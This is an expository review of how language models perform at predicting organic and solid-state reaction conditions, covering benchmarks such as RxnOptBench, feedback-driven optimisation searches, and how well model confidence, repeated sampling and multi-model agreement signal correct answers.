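The seven models are now old, and nobody appears to have published the same test on the leading models of late 2026. *What Do LLMs Use to Judge Synthesis Recipes?* (van Tilborg, Pasca and colleagues, 2026) describes the closest experiment, on OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol. The researchers argue that existing benchmarks may mostly measure whether models can rediscover published recipes, so they produced their own data by trying to make eight oxides under the same 30 sets of conditions and measuring the purity of each product. They then gave GPT-5.6-Sol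 pairs of recipes for the same oxide and asked which would give the purer product.

GPT-5.6-Sol chose correctly between two recipes 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Hiding the names of the oxide and its ingredients lowered its accuracy by only 4 points, to 68%, while hiding the temperatures lowered it by about 14 points. It also chose the hotter recipe in 72% of comparisons, and it did well on oxides for which hotter firing was better.

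Recall of particular recipes doesn't explain these results well. One of the eight oxides was LLZO, a battery material with many published recipes, and the model was right about it 66% of the time, compared with 86% for an oxide with no more than three published reports. Chemical knowledge did help with one oxide that formed only at low temperature, since accuracy on it fell by 37 points when van Tilborg and colleagues hid the chemistry. GPT-5.6-Sol seems to have learned a general rule that hotter is better, along with some of the exceptions. Similar rules and typical values could explain much of older models' accuracy on the 1,000 recipes, even if those models memorised few of them.

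A model with retrieval doesn't have to rely on memory. *Interpretable physics-informed retrieval-augmented generation language model for end-to-end inorganic crystal synthesis planning* (2026) tested such a system on 47 recently reported materials. The temperature score covered only the 37 for which the system got the method and the main ingredients right. The mean absolute error was 92 °C, which is lower than the 101 °C of the best single model without retrieval, but the scoring was more generous because any overlap between the predicted and reported ranges counted as zero error.

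### Why times are harder than temperatures

Prein and colleagues asked for times in the prompt of the 1,000-recipe test but left them out of the error scores. They explain that durations depend strongly on human preference, so earlier models that predicted them had tended to capture "researcher noise". The spread of reported sintering times supports this explanation. Their standard deviation was 12.0 hours, more than the average of 10.8 hours, while the standard deviation of sintering temperatures was only 19% of the average.

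A recorded reaction time can reflect the chemist's preference. Suppose a chemist leaves the earlier worked example running overnight, though it needs only 4 hours at 35 °C, and writes "16 h" in the notebook. The entry is accurate and the recipe works, but the 16 hours reflect the chemist's schedule more than the speed of the reaction. A colleague who starts the same reaction in the morning and follows it by thin-layer chromatography might write "4 h". If a test includes only the 16-hour version, a model that answers "4 h" is scored as 12 hours off.

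Reported times also tend to be longer than necessary. Chemists seldom publish reactions stopped far too early, because the yields are poor, but a reaction left running too long often gives the same yield as one stopped on time. A published time is therefore better evidence that the time is enough than that the reaction needs all of it. Some products, however, decompose or react further in the flask, and for them 16 hours can be worse than 4.

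Vaucher and colleagues found 47,299 reactions that appeared in patents more than once with different procedures, and noted that some worked equally well at different temperatures or for different durations. They randomly kept one procedure for each reaction, so the other successful procedures no longer counted as correct answers.

Chemists also choose furnace times to fit the working day. The recipes in the prompt from Prein and colleagues include steps of 24, 48 and 72 hours, and almost all the times are even numbers. A chemist could learn from these recipes which durations are customary, but not how quickly any of the compounds forms.

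For barium titanate, Prein and colleagues compared 24 published recipes with 24 answers from Gemini 2.0 Flash. Gemini's times clustered tightly around the average, while some of the published times were much longer. They also combined eight answers each from Gemini, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek Chat v3. This set matched the literature better, including some of the longer times and a group of sintering temperatures near 1,200 °C that were missing from Gemini's 24 answers.

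Some of this narrowness probably comes from the "sampling temperature", a software setting, unrelated to heat, that controls how random the choice of each token is. At a setting of 1, the software draws tokens in proportion to the model's probabilities. Prein and colleagues set it to 0.1 for every model, which raises the ratio between any two probabilities to the tenth power. If a model gave "6" twice the probability of "12", the software would choose "6" about a thousand times as often. Twenty-four answers at that setting mostly repeat the model's most probable answer. Mixing three models adds variety partly because their most probable answers differ. A user who asks the same question three times and gets "6 hours" each time could easily think the model is certain when the low setting caused the repetition.

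A model may also repeat the same time for very different materials. Prein and colleagues print ten of the recipes that GPT-4.1 generated for training SyntMTE, for compounds ranging from a caesium silicate to an alloy of yttrium, aluminium and cobalt. Twelve of the 20 times are 6 hours. Ten recipes are a small sample, but such different materials are unlikely to need the same time so often.

Most specialised predictors, including SyntMTE and QUARC, don't predict time. Noh and colleagues are among the few who test time predictions. They found that CondMSP's predictions for the longest heating time in a recipe were off by 12.4 hours on average, while those of two earlier programs they retested were off by 13.1 and 15.4 hours. The root-mean-square errors were around 25 hours, so some predictions missed by more than a day.

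It is hard to tell whether an average error of 12 hours reflects any skill. On the 1,000 recipes from Prein and colleagues, always guessing the average sintering time gave an error of only 8.5 hours. That test used different recipes and its score didn't single out the longest step, so CondMSP isn't necessarily worse than a constant guess. But Noh and colleagues don't include a constant guess in their comparison. Their training data was also incomplete, since only 42% of the 27,110 records gave the temperature, time and atmosphere together.

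An average error in hours is a crude measure because being off by 4 hours matters much more for a 2-hour step than for a 48-hour one. For this reason, Noh and colleagues trained part of their system on the logarithm of the time.

### Whole procedures for organic reactions

Before chat assistants became common, Vaucher and colleagues at IBM trained models from scratch to write complete organic procedures, using 693,517 examples from patents. The best model took an equation that listed the starting materials, reagents, solvents and product, and generated the steps, such as what to add, how long to stir and when to filter.

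The test used ranges instead of exact temperatures and durations, because reactions usually tolerate some variation and patents often report these values inaccurately. One range ran from 10 to 40 °C and another from 3 to 10 hours. This is a sensible way to handle noisy data, but it makes the test lenient. A reaction with an activation energy of 80 kJ/mol runs about 26 times faster at 40 °C than at 10 °C, yet the test counted both temperatures as the same answer.

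Vaucher and colleagues' best model reproduced the whole procedure exactly in only 3.6% of the 69,352 test cases. In another 2.8%, the only difference was in the details of a single stirring step, such as its temperature or duration. Exact matches are a harsh standard for a long procedure, so they also had a trained organic chemist judge 500 predicted procedures alongside the patent versions, without knowing which was which. The chemist considered 313 of the predictions and 299 of the patent versions adequate. Matching the patent versions is less impressive when the chemist considered two-fifths of them inadequate. The chemist judged the procedures by reading them, and nobody ran the reactions.

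QFANG, the procedure-writing system that Liu and colleagues at Microsoft described in December 2025, is a much stronger successor. They prepared 905,990 patent procedures, trained QFANG on those published up to July 2023, and tested it on those from the following year. Splitting the data by date resembles real use better than the random split in the IBM study, but it doesn't rule out earlier exposure to the test patents. Qwen3, the general model QFANG was built from, and GPT-5, its main rival in the test, both came out in 2025, so either may have seen those patents in its original training.

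GPT-5, unlike QFANG, was given the retrieved examples described earlier. One of the scores was BLEU-4, which measures how many runs of one to four words a text shares with a reference text. QFANG scored 61.3 out of 100, and GPT-5 scored 56.4 with one retrieved example and 54.4 with three. Copying the procedure of the most similar known reaction scored 39.1.

Text-overlap scores are a poor way to check a temperature or time. Changing "Wait for 2.00 hours" to "Wait for 20.00 hours" alters one number in a long procedure and barely affects the score. Liu and colleagues similarly point out that confusing sodium hydride with sodium hydroxide, a much milder base, lowers the score only slightly but could be dangerous.

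They therefore also used GPT-5 as a judge. It compared each procedure with the patent version and gave up to 40 points for the reaction and its amounts, 30 for work-up and purification, 20 for conditions and 10 for safety. QFANG averaged 78.2 points, and GPT-5 with three retrieved examples averaged 67.8. Grading its own work could have raised GPT-5's score. But the judge also deducted points for departures from a fixed format that QFANG had trained on, which could have favored QFANG.

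Liu and colleagues tested the judge on patent procedures they had deliberately altered. Harmless changes, such as writing "MeOH" for methanol, left the score at 90.5. A nonsensical reagent lowered it to 39.1, and swapping two critical steps lowered it to 39.7. They didn't try a wrong temperature or time, so it isn't clear whether one would lower the score. They describe the 20 points for conditions as covering solvents and reagents, and neither the main paper nor its appendix gives separate scores for temperature or time. QFANG's lead over GPT-5 is therefore not evidence that QFANG's temperatures or times are more accurate.

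The paper's examples don't settle the matter either. In one, the patent's chemists stirred a mixture at 0 °C for an hour and a half, then at 40 °C overnight, and got a 4% yield. QFANG proposed using less of one reagent, adding a catalyst and running the reaction for 1 hour. Liu and colleagues present this as correcting a flawed recipe. Their chemical argument is plausible, but they report no experiment, and a test that compared QFANG's time with the patent's would count the 1 hour as a large error. In another, QFANG proposed running a 50-kilogram reaction at 89–90 °C for 2 hours. The prompt supplied the temperature, so only the time came from the model.

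## Choosing conditions for reactions the model has not seen

A model can succeed on a published reaction by remembering the recipe, but for a new reaction it has to judge which of several plausible conditions would work best. Chemists often face this problem, for example when they change one group on a familiar starting material and the usual conditions stop working. Van Tilborg and colleagues tested this judgement for oxides with the pairs of furnace recipes they gave GPT-5.6-Sol. *RxnOptBench*, which researchers in Shanghai published in October 2026, tests it for organic reactions on a much larger scale.

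### Questions made from screening tables

RxnOptBench contains 552 condition-screening tables from 232 papers published in 2025, and six chemistry interns checked each table against its paper. The typical table varies three conditions and reports seven combinations. The choice of conditions usually has a large effect on yield, with a median gap of 69 percentage points between the best and worst yields in a table. The researchers turned the tables into 4,773 questions and gave them to nine general language models and three specialised in chemistry. Because the papers are recent, the models are less likely to have memorised the results, though they still could have.

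The questions take three forms:

- Choosing one condition: everything is fixed except, say, the temperature, and the model picks from the values the chemists tried.
- Choosing a set: the model picks from complete rows of the table.
- Composing a set: the model gets a separate list of values for each condition and picks one from each list.

In one of the single-condition questions, the model must choose a ligand, a molecule that attaches to the metal in a catalyst and changes how it behaves. The reaction uses palladium at 50 °C to join pyrazole, a small ring containing nitrogen, to a larger ring. The chemists had tried four ligands, with these yields: DPEphos 96%, BINAP 35%, DPPF 21% and triphenylphosphine 0%. All four are commonly used with palladium, so knowing what chemists usually use isn't enough to identify the best one. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and two other models chose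 DPEphos. Four models chose BINAP, one chose DPPF, and two chose triphenylphosphine.

The best results on each type of question, without any earlier experiments to look at, were:

| | Random guessing | Best model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing one condition (1,039 questions) | 36.5% | 48.6% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Choosing a set (552) | 17.8% | 36.8% (Claude Opus 4.7) |
| Composing a set (552) | 5.9% | 16.1% (GPT-5.5) |

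The models' answers clearly reflect some knowledge of the reactions, but even the most accurate model picked the best single condition less than half the time. The three models specialised in chemistry did worse than the general ones, and two of them did no better than random guessing when choosing single conditions.

These percentages use the best-result standard, so an answer can be wrong and still give plenty of product. For this reason the researchers also gave partial credit:

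score = (yield × selectivity of the chosen option) / (yield × selectivity of the best option)

Selectivity is the share of the product that has the desired arrangement of atoms, and it counts toward the score only where the paper reports it. Choosing BINAP in the ligand question scores 0.36, because its result of 35% is 36% of the best option's 96%. On single-condition questions, Claude's choices averaged 0.76 of the best result on offer, and random guesses averaged 0.67. Much of that success is due to the chemists, who had already narrowed the options to values worth trying.

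A chat user rarely supplies such a list. A model asked an open-ended question about temperature can give far worse answers than any in the table, or good ones that the chemists never tried.

### Scores for temperature and time

The researchers also broke the results down by the condition in question. The shares of correct answers for three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, were:

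| | Temperature, alone (104 questions) | Time, alone (95) | Temperature, within a set (194) | Time, within a set (202) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 52.9% | 47.4% | 52.6% | 40.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 49.0% | 46.3% | 53.6% | 46.5% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 44.2% | 35.8% | 48.5% | 42.6% |

When only the temperature varied, DeepSeek scored highest, at 52.9%. GPT-5.5 scored 50.0%, Gemini 3.1 Pro 46.2%, and Claude Opus 4.7, the best model on single conditions overall, 45.2%. With only about 100 questions, each score has a margin of error of roughly plus or minus 10 points, so the order of the models means little. When composing sets, GPT-5.5 got the temperature right 53.6% of the time and the time right 43.1% of the time. GLM-5.1 scored 50.5% on temperature and 49.0% on time.

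These numbers are hard to interpret as measures of skill because RxnOptBench has no separate chance rate for temperature or time. Guessing would be right 50% of the time on a question with only two temperatures to choose from. ChemDFM, one of the chemistry models that did no better than guessing overall, still got 40.4% of the temperatures and 42.1% of the times right. If guessing would score about 40% on these questions, the best model's advantage on temperature is closer to 13 points than 16.

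All six models with known scores for both time and temperature did worse on time when composing sets of conditions. The same pattern appeared with furnace recipes, where one explanation was that reported times reflect chemists' schedules. That explanation is weaker here because the chemists deliberately varied the time to see its effect. Time would also be harder to guess if the list contained more times than temperatures, so the difference may not come from the chemistry.

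### Why half-right conditions make a poor set

When GPT-5.5 composed sets of conditions, it picked the right value for a given condition about half the time but got only 16.1% of the sets right. Most of that drop occurs because every condition in a set must be right. A model that gets each of three conditions right half the time, independently of the others, gets all three right 12.5% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). The success rate for guessing drops in the same way, from about 36% for each condition to 5.9% for complete sets.

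The cost of one wrong value depends on the reaction. One question concerns a light-driven reaction that forms a three-membered ring, with two options each for temperature, time and solvent. That makes eight possible combinations, and the chemists had reported four of them:

| Temperature | Time | Solvent | Yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 °C | 24 h | DMSO | 80% |
| 40 °C | 24 h | DMSO | 57% |
| 35 °C | 12 h | DMSO | 36% |
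| 35 °C | 24 h | DMF | 26% |

Claude, GPT-5.5, Gemini and Kimi-K2.6 found the best combination of solvent, temperature and time. GLM-5.1, MiniMax-M2.7 and Qwen3.5 chose the right temperature and time but the wrong solvent, and a chemist who followed them would have got a 26% yield instead of 80%. The table also shows that raising the temperature by 5 °C lowered the yield by 23 percentage points.

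The remaining five models chose combinations that the chemists hadn't reported, which count as wrong. Of Gemini's 552 composed sets, 83 were the best in their table, 191 were reported combinations with worse results and 278 were unreported combinations. Some unreported combinations might work well, so GPT-5.5's 16.1% is only the share of its answers known to be the best.

The RxnOptBench paper argues that the main difficulty for models is weighing several conditions together, because every model had a lower average score when choosing whole sets than when choosing single conditions. But the score for random guessing dropped much further, from 0.67 to 0.54, while Claude's dropped only from 0.76 to 0.73, so Claude beat guessing by more on whole sets. One of the paper's examples supports its argument more directly. Three strong models chose the better of two catalysts for a reaction, but every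 model failed when the same reaction came with ten combinations of catalyst and solvent.

In another example, the best catalyst for a light-driven reaction was an organic dye called 4CzIPN, but five of the 12 models chose a widely used iridium compound instead. This resembles the popularity problem, though a single case can't establish that popularity was the reason.

### What happened when models saw earlier results

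For some questions, the researchers made two versions that differed only in whether the model saw precedents. The precedents were two to five other experiments from the same table, with their yields. The researchers left out the best result and any experiment that was an answer choice.

On single-condition questions, the precedents raised the general models' accuracy by 13 to 18 points. In one palladium coupling, only one of the 12 models chose the right catalyst without help, and ten did so after seeing a related result. On questions about whole sets of conditions, the same kind of help made no difference or lowered accuracy. RxnOptBench suggests that a clue about one condition distracts a model that has to choose two or more. Another possible reason is that an experiment that differs from the options in several ways doesn't show which difference changed the yield.

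The precedents in this test came from the same reaction, so they are more like entries in a chemist's own notebook than papers found by a search engine. A retrieval system that finds only similar reactions may help less. For a reaction that no one has run before, a chemist can get precedents this close only by running some experiments.

The results also come from older models. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have since released newer ones, which may do better. Each model answered each question once. On multiple-choice questions, it was instructed to reply with only the number of an option, which could have lowered the scores of any model that wasn't set to reason before answering.

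### Searching with feedback

A chemist who can run 20 experiments doesn't need the model's first suggestion to be right. MacKnight, Regio and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-trained knowledge elevates large language models beyond traditional chemical reaction optimizers*, tested 18 models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI in this setting. Each model suggested an experiment, received the result and used all the results so far to suggest the next one, for up to 20 experiments. The researchers repeated this search 20 times for every model on each of six datasets.

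No one carried out new experiments. In each dataset, chemists had already measured all or nearly all of the combinations, so software could look up the result of any suggestion:

| Reaction | What the model could choose | Measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Suzuki coupling, scored by conversion | two starting materials, a package of conditions | 960 |
| Suzuki coupling, scored by yield | two starting materials, base, ligand, solvent | 3,696 |
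| Buchwald–Hartwig coupling | one starting material, base, ligand, additive | 4,608 |
| Reductive amination | one starting material, amounts of two reagents, solvent, concentration | 768 |
| Amide coupling | two starting materials, a package of conditions | 648 |
| Chan–Lam coupling | two starting materials, catalyst, solvent, base | 5,684 |

The main comparison was with Bayesian optimisation, the standard statistical method for choosing experiments. It fits a model to the results so far to predict the yield of every untried combination of conditions and estimate how uncertain each prediction is. It picks the next experiment by balancing high predicted yields against large uncertainties, since a combination with an uncertain prediction might give an excellent yield. The basic method uses no knowledge of chemistry, although users can supply numerical descriptions of the molecules.

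On the five datasets with a single goal, the leading language models matched or beat Bayesian optimisation. Their advantage was clearest on the Buchwald–Hartwig and reductive amination datasets, where good conditions were hard to find. The effect size there (Cliff's delta) was above 0.5, which means that, if there are no ties, a randomly chosen language-model search beat a randomly chosen Bayesian one at least three times in four. On some other datasets, Bayesian optimisation significantly beat many of the language models. It also did better on the Chan–Lam dataset, where the aim was to raise the yield of one product while limiting another.

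Older models could do worse. Zhang and colleagues ran an earlier comparison on Buchwald–Hartwig data while developing the Chemma system described below. GPT-4's average best yield levelled off at about 93%, even after 100 experiments, while Bayesian optimisation got close to 100% in about 50.

The newer models might have succeeded partly by memorizing results, since some of the datasets are well known. MacKnight and colleagues reply that the models also did well on the amide dataset, which was probably too recent to be in their training data. That makes it less likely that the models were reproducing individual results from memory. But chemists have studied amide couplings very thoroughly, so success on this dataset is weaker evidence of how models would do on an unfamiliar type of reaction.

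Two gaps in the study matter more here. None of its six datasets varied temperature or time, and MacKnight and colleagues recommend Bayesian optimisation for continuous variables such as these. In all six, the models could also choose the starting materials. A search can therefore raise its best yield by switching to a more reactive starting material, which a chemist who needs a particular molecule often cannot do. The paper discloses that two of the researchers run a consultancy that evaluates AI models and that Anthropic supplied credits for using its models.

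### Why feedback changes the task

A search counts as a success if any of its experiments works well, which makes it much more forgiving than a single question. Suppose that 5% of the possible combinations are good. One random choice succeeds 5% of the time, but 20 different random choices include at least one good combination about 64% of the time:

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If 10% of the combinations are good, the figure rises to about 88%. On the Suzuki conversion dataset, random choices typically reached almost 100% conversion, so no method could do much better. A high final yield therefore doesn't show that the first suggestion was good.

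Trial results also provide information that a model may have no other way of getting. Suppose a chemist has no recipe for the earlier dioxane reaction, which needs 80 °C for 16 hours, and an assistant suggests 25 °C. After 16 hours, only 2% of the starting material has reacted. The chemist tries 50 °C for the same time and gets 21% conversion. For a first-order reaction, kt equals −ln(1 − conversion), which is about 0.020 at 25 °C and 0.236 at 50 °C, so the reaction ran nearly 12 times faster at the higher temperature. With that ratio, the Arrhenius equation gives an activation energy of about 79 kJ/mol and predicts 95% conversion in 16 hours at about 81 °C.

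The two poor results give the activation energy, which recipes leave out, so the third experiment should come close to the right temperature. A real reaction may fit the calculation less well, because 2% conversion is hard to measure accurately and the calculation ignores side reactions and catalysts losing activity. Still, an assistant given only the names of the molecules could not have done this calculation, and the first answer could be 55 °C off without ruining the search. This approach works only if the failed trials are small and safe, because a guess that is too high can be dangerous.

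Feedback helps only if the model uses it properly. MacKnight and colleagues told their models never to suggest the same experiment twice, but some did anyway. Those models tended to settle early on mediocre conditions and finish with poor results. Ordinary software can reject repeated suggestions, as the Bayesian methods do automatically.

### Chemma's laboratory test

In *Large Language Models to Accelerate Organic Chemistry Synthesis*, Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) trained LLaMA-2-7b, a small general language model, on 1.28 million questions and answers about reactions. They then used the resulting system, Chemma, with real experiments to look for conditions for a previously unreported Suzuki coupling that joins a nitrogen-containing ring to an aromatic one.

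The chemists chose the base, the additives and the first solvent, p-xylene, from experience. In the first round they tested nine ligands, two suggested by Chemma and seven they chose themselves, and every yield was below 15%. They then trained Chemma further on these results and asked it for three more ligands. At the same time, they changed the solvent to 1,4-dioxane. One of the new ligands, tri(1-adamantyl)phosphine, gave a 67% yield. The last three of the 15 experiments tested other solvents and did not improve the yield. The best conditions gave yields between 45% and 67% with four more starting materials.

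Finding workable conditions for a new reaction in 15 experiments is a useful result. Chemma's contribution is harder to judge, because the ligands and the solvent changed in the same round and the chemists had suggested the new solvent, dioxane. One of the original nine ligands might also have worked in dioxane. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that Chemma couldn't give effective answers for the unreported reaction without the chemists' feedback. Its two suggestions in the first round were as poor as the chemists'.

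Chemma also proposed ligands that nobody had reported before. The researchers made three and tested them in a different reaction. Two gave yields of 6% and 16%, and the third was barely active. The search for the new coupling didn't include temperature or time, so its success doesn't show that Chemma can recommend either. In Chemistry World's *LLMs could rewrite how AIs predict reactions and plan syntheses*, chemists welcomed the approach but warned against depending on such models unthinkingly.

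### Searches with newer models

Later work has made language models' advantage over statistical methods look less certain. Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, compared five models, including GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5, with published statistical methods on seven datasets. Only some of the datasets were about reactions; others covered subjects such as proteins and materials. The language models beat the best statistical method on two datasets, neither about reaction conditions, and fell short on others. No setup decisively beat the average statistical method across all seven.

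To find out how much chemical knowledge contributed, Akke and colleagues ran the searches with full chemical names, with labels instead of names but the chemical descriptions kept, and with all the chemistry hidden. The knowledge saved about one batch of experiments on average, but that estimate is very uncertain, ranging from slight harm to about two and a half batches saved. Hiding only the names made little difference, so the models seem to have reasoned more from the descriptions than from memories of particular chemicals.

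The models' knowledge sometimes made their recommendations worse. GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.5 consistently avoided CgMe-PPh, the best ligand in one of the datasets, whether or not they could reason first or use a statistical tool. In one of Chemma's simulated searches, its second suggestion used the same ligand and gave a 91% yield. Chemma's extra training on reaction data may explain the difference.

The models also gave too much weight to new results. Akke and colleagues estimated which values each model favoured at every step, using its written reasoning and, separately, its choices. The first batch of results overrode most of what the model had favoured before. In a laboratory, one bad result may come from a weighing mistake or wet solvent, so a model that reacts this strongly could abandon a good temperature after a single failure.

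The models also kept choosing combinations close to ones they had already tried. They mentioned exploration in their reasoning in 92% of cases, but mostly avoided the regions where a new experiment would have been most informative. Giving them a statistical tool helped only partly. MacKnight and colleagues, by contrast, had found that language models explored more widely than Bayesian optimisation. The two studies may disagree because they measured exploration differently. MacKnight and colleagues measured how evenly a search used the available options for each condition, while Akke and colleagues measured how far each new combination was from earlier ones. A model that changes one ingredient at a time can try many options while keeping each new combination close to an earlier one.

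Choosing a temperature and time means searching over numbers, which is a somewhat different skill from choosing between ligands. Hu, Chennakesavalu and Graff (2026), in *Frontier LLMs are effective batch optimizers*, tested this skill in three Anthropic models, the newest of which was Opus 5, using mathematical functions with known best points in place of reactions. Opus 5 was the strongest of the three and beat a standard Bayesian method on most of ten problems. But it sometimes recognised a famous function and recalled where the best point was. When Hu and colleagues disguised the functions by stretching, flipping and reordering their inputs, Opus 5 did worse on the problems with more variables.

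When the problems had few variables, it handled the disguised versions about as well as the originals. That is encouraging for a search over temperature and time, the only two variables left once the chemist has fixed everything else. But the models had 120 exact evaluations for each problem, and few chemists can run that many experiments or measure yields without error.

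## Whether confidence and sources tell the user when to trust an answer

A chemist with time for only one experiment can't test several suggestions to see which are good. The model's stated confidence would help if it were higher for right answers than for wrong ones. The chemist could also repeat the question, ask a second model, or look at the sources cited in the answer.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that 80% of the answers it gives at 80% confidence are right. For temperatures, this is easier to test with ranges than with single numbers. Suppose a chemist takes 100 published recipes and asks a model to give, for each one, a range that contains the reported temperature with 90% confidence. For the earlier dioxane recipe, which reports 80 °C, a range of 70–90 °C is a hit and a range of 20–60 °C is a miss. A calibrated model would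 score about 90 hits. The standard deviation from chance is √(100 × 0.9 × 0.1) = 3, so any count from 84 to 96, within two standard deviations, would be unremarkable.

*LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, on questions that called for rough estimates, such as the number of pennies needed to cover Pennsylvania. When the researchers asked for ranges with 90% confidence, 63% of the ranges contained the correct answer. Asking for 99% confidence raised that only to 64%.

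Larger models did no better on harder material. In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) asked 11 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, for population statistics such as the share of Americans who have smoked. The models' 95% confidence ranges contained the true value only 9 to 44% of the time, and longer reasoning didn't consistently help. In *CausalDS* (2026), a test on data-science problems, all 12 models also fell short of 95%, though some gave only a few ranges. Nobody appears to have published how often models' ranges for reaction temperatures or times contain the true value.

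Epstein and colleagues largely corrected the ranges with a statistical method called conformal prediction, as did Hobor and colleagues. In the simpler version, the chemist measures how far each of the 100 reported temperatures lies outside its range, counting distances inside the range as negative, then sorts the distances and takes the 91st smallest (0.9 × 101, rounded up). The chemist widens every later range by that amount at both ends. On average, at least 90% of the new ranges will contain the reported value if the new reactions are like the old ones, so the guarantee doesn't cover unfamiliar chemistry.

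The corrected ranges can also be too wide to use. If the 91st distance is 15 °C, 70–90 °C becomes 55–105 °C. Under the earlier assumptions about the dioxane reaction, 16 hours at 55 °C gives only 31% conversion, and 105 °C is above the solvent's boiling point.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. *CALIBER* (2026) points out that a model can look well calibrated by giving its average accuracy as its confidence every time. If it is right on 70 questions out of 100 and always gives 70%, its confidence matches its accuracy but doesn't help the user find the 30 wrong answers.

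### Stated confidence in chemistry

The best-known evidence from chemistry comes from ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 questions. Researchers at the University of Jena put them to models such as GPT-4, and some of them to 19 chemists, and published the results in *Nature Chemistry* in 2025. According to the university's account of the work (Körner, *Artificial intelligence in modern chemistry*), the best models often gave wrong answers with great confidence, while the chemists hesitated more and sometimes admitted that they weren't sure. The difference was especially clear when they predicted NMR spectra, which chemists use to work out a molecule's structure. The models tested are now well out of date.

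Later results are mixed. On Brazilian university entrance exams, *Alvorada-Bench* (2025) found that over 90% of high-confidence answers were correct and that accuracy fell steadily as stated uncertainty rose. But exam questions have one agreed answer and cover widely taught material, so they are a poor guide to reaction conditions. In *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026), models marked students' chemistry answers. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 14 percentage points for one version of Alibaba's Qwen3 and 20 points for another. A third model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave confidence above 80% for most answers, so a stated confidence of 85% from such a model may be relatively low.

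*Do LLMs Know When They Are Wrong About Molecules?* (Busch, Tacke and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Seven models predicted properties of molecules, such as how strongly a compound prefers a fatty solvent to water, and gave an uncertainty with each prediction. Busch and colleagues ranked the predictions by uncertainty and by actual error on three datasets that the models didn't appear to have memorised. The correlation between the two rankings was mostly between 0.2 and 0.4 and never above 0.46, where 1 is perfect agreement.

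That is weak, but about as good as the uncertainty from conventional statistical models trained on the same molecules. On a dataset of antiviral compounds, keeping only the least uncertain half of the predictions typically cut the error by 16 to 32%.

The fourth dataset contained solubilities that most of the models had partly memorised. For this dataset, Busch and colleagues divided Sonnet 5.5's typical error by its stated uncertainty, which should give about 1. The ratio was 0.42 for molecules whose published value at least one model had reproduced and 1.27 for the rest, so the stated uncertainty was more than twice as large as it should have been for the first group and too small for the second. If the same is true of recipes, a model will overstate its uncertainty about well-known reactions and understate it for obscure ones, where a user most needs a warning.

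### Asking the same model again

Suppose a chemist asks five times for the temperature of the dioxane reaction and gets 20, 25, 25, 25 and 30 °C. The answers average 25 °C and differ from that average by only about 3 °C, but all are at least 50 °C too low. Repeating a question shows only how much the answers vary, so it can't reveal an error they all share, and averaging them doesn't remove that error.

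Scattered answers are still a useful warning. If the five answers had ranged from 25 to 120 °C, the chemist would know not to rely on any one of them. Close agreement is harder to interpret because it can result from the software's randomness setting, as with the near-identical furnace times for barium titanate.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) measured how often a model's repeated answers agree with each other but are wrong. Students on a graduate course put difficult science questions to several OpenAI models, drawing 50 answers to each question. In 77% of cases, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's answers agreed with each other, but the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent but slightly more accurate. Agreement was weakly correlated with accuracy for every model. GPT-4.1 is an old model, but a smaller check on Claude models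 up to Opus 4.7 found similar overconfidence.

Busch and colleagues also compared the spread of three repeated predictions with the models' stated uncertainty. The spread predicted error better in 24 of 42 comparisons on the memorised solubilities, but in only 8 of 126 on the other datasets. Repeating a prediction seems to help mainly when the model is recalling a published value, which the chemist could look up.

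### Asking a second model

A different model might make different mistakes. How much protection that gives depends on how far the mistakes overlap. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that two models both accept a false claim as

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the rates at which each model accepts false claims, and ρ is the correlation between their errors. If each model accepts 20% of false claims and the errors are independent, 4% get past both. If the correlation is 0.25, about the average that Gorbett and colleagues found in the models' written answers, twice as many get past both, or 8%. The second model still rejects 60% of the false claims that the first accepts.

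In tests of 15 open-weight models, up to 37% of the claims that two models both accepted were false. Pairing models from different developers made the errors less correlated but barely changed how often both models accepted the same false claim. Better models may not solve the problem, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models had more strongly correlated errors.

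Adding more models brings little improvement for the same reason. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models judge how pairs of sentences relate to each other. The average correlation between their errors was 0.391, which makes the panel worth

9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) ≈ 2.2

independent votes. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, which is good but far below the near-certainty that nine independent votes would give. On questions about Colombian law, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3% of the time and the best single model 90.5%, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). The furnace temperatures described earlier, where averaging three models' answers barely helped, fit this pattern.

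Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that doesn't require the user to know the correct answer. The user asks the model about two opposite claims separately, for example that a reaction gives more product after 16 hours at 60 °C than at 80 °C, and that it gives less. If the model accepts both, it is wrong about at least one. But a model can also pass the check by consistently accepting the false claim and rejecting the true one, so passing is no reason to trust the answer.

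### Models as judges

A second model can also criticise the first one's answer instead of producing its own, but this went badly in an early chemistry test. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (Bran, Cox and colleagues, 2023) compared GPT-4 alone with ChemCrow, a version of GPT-4 connected to chemistry software. Expert chemists preferred ChemCrow's answers, especially on harder tasks. A separate copy of GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the answers from GPT-4 alone, which were fluent and looked complete but often contained clear errors. Bran and colleagues explain that a model without the knowledge to answer a question can't mark the answer either.

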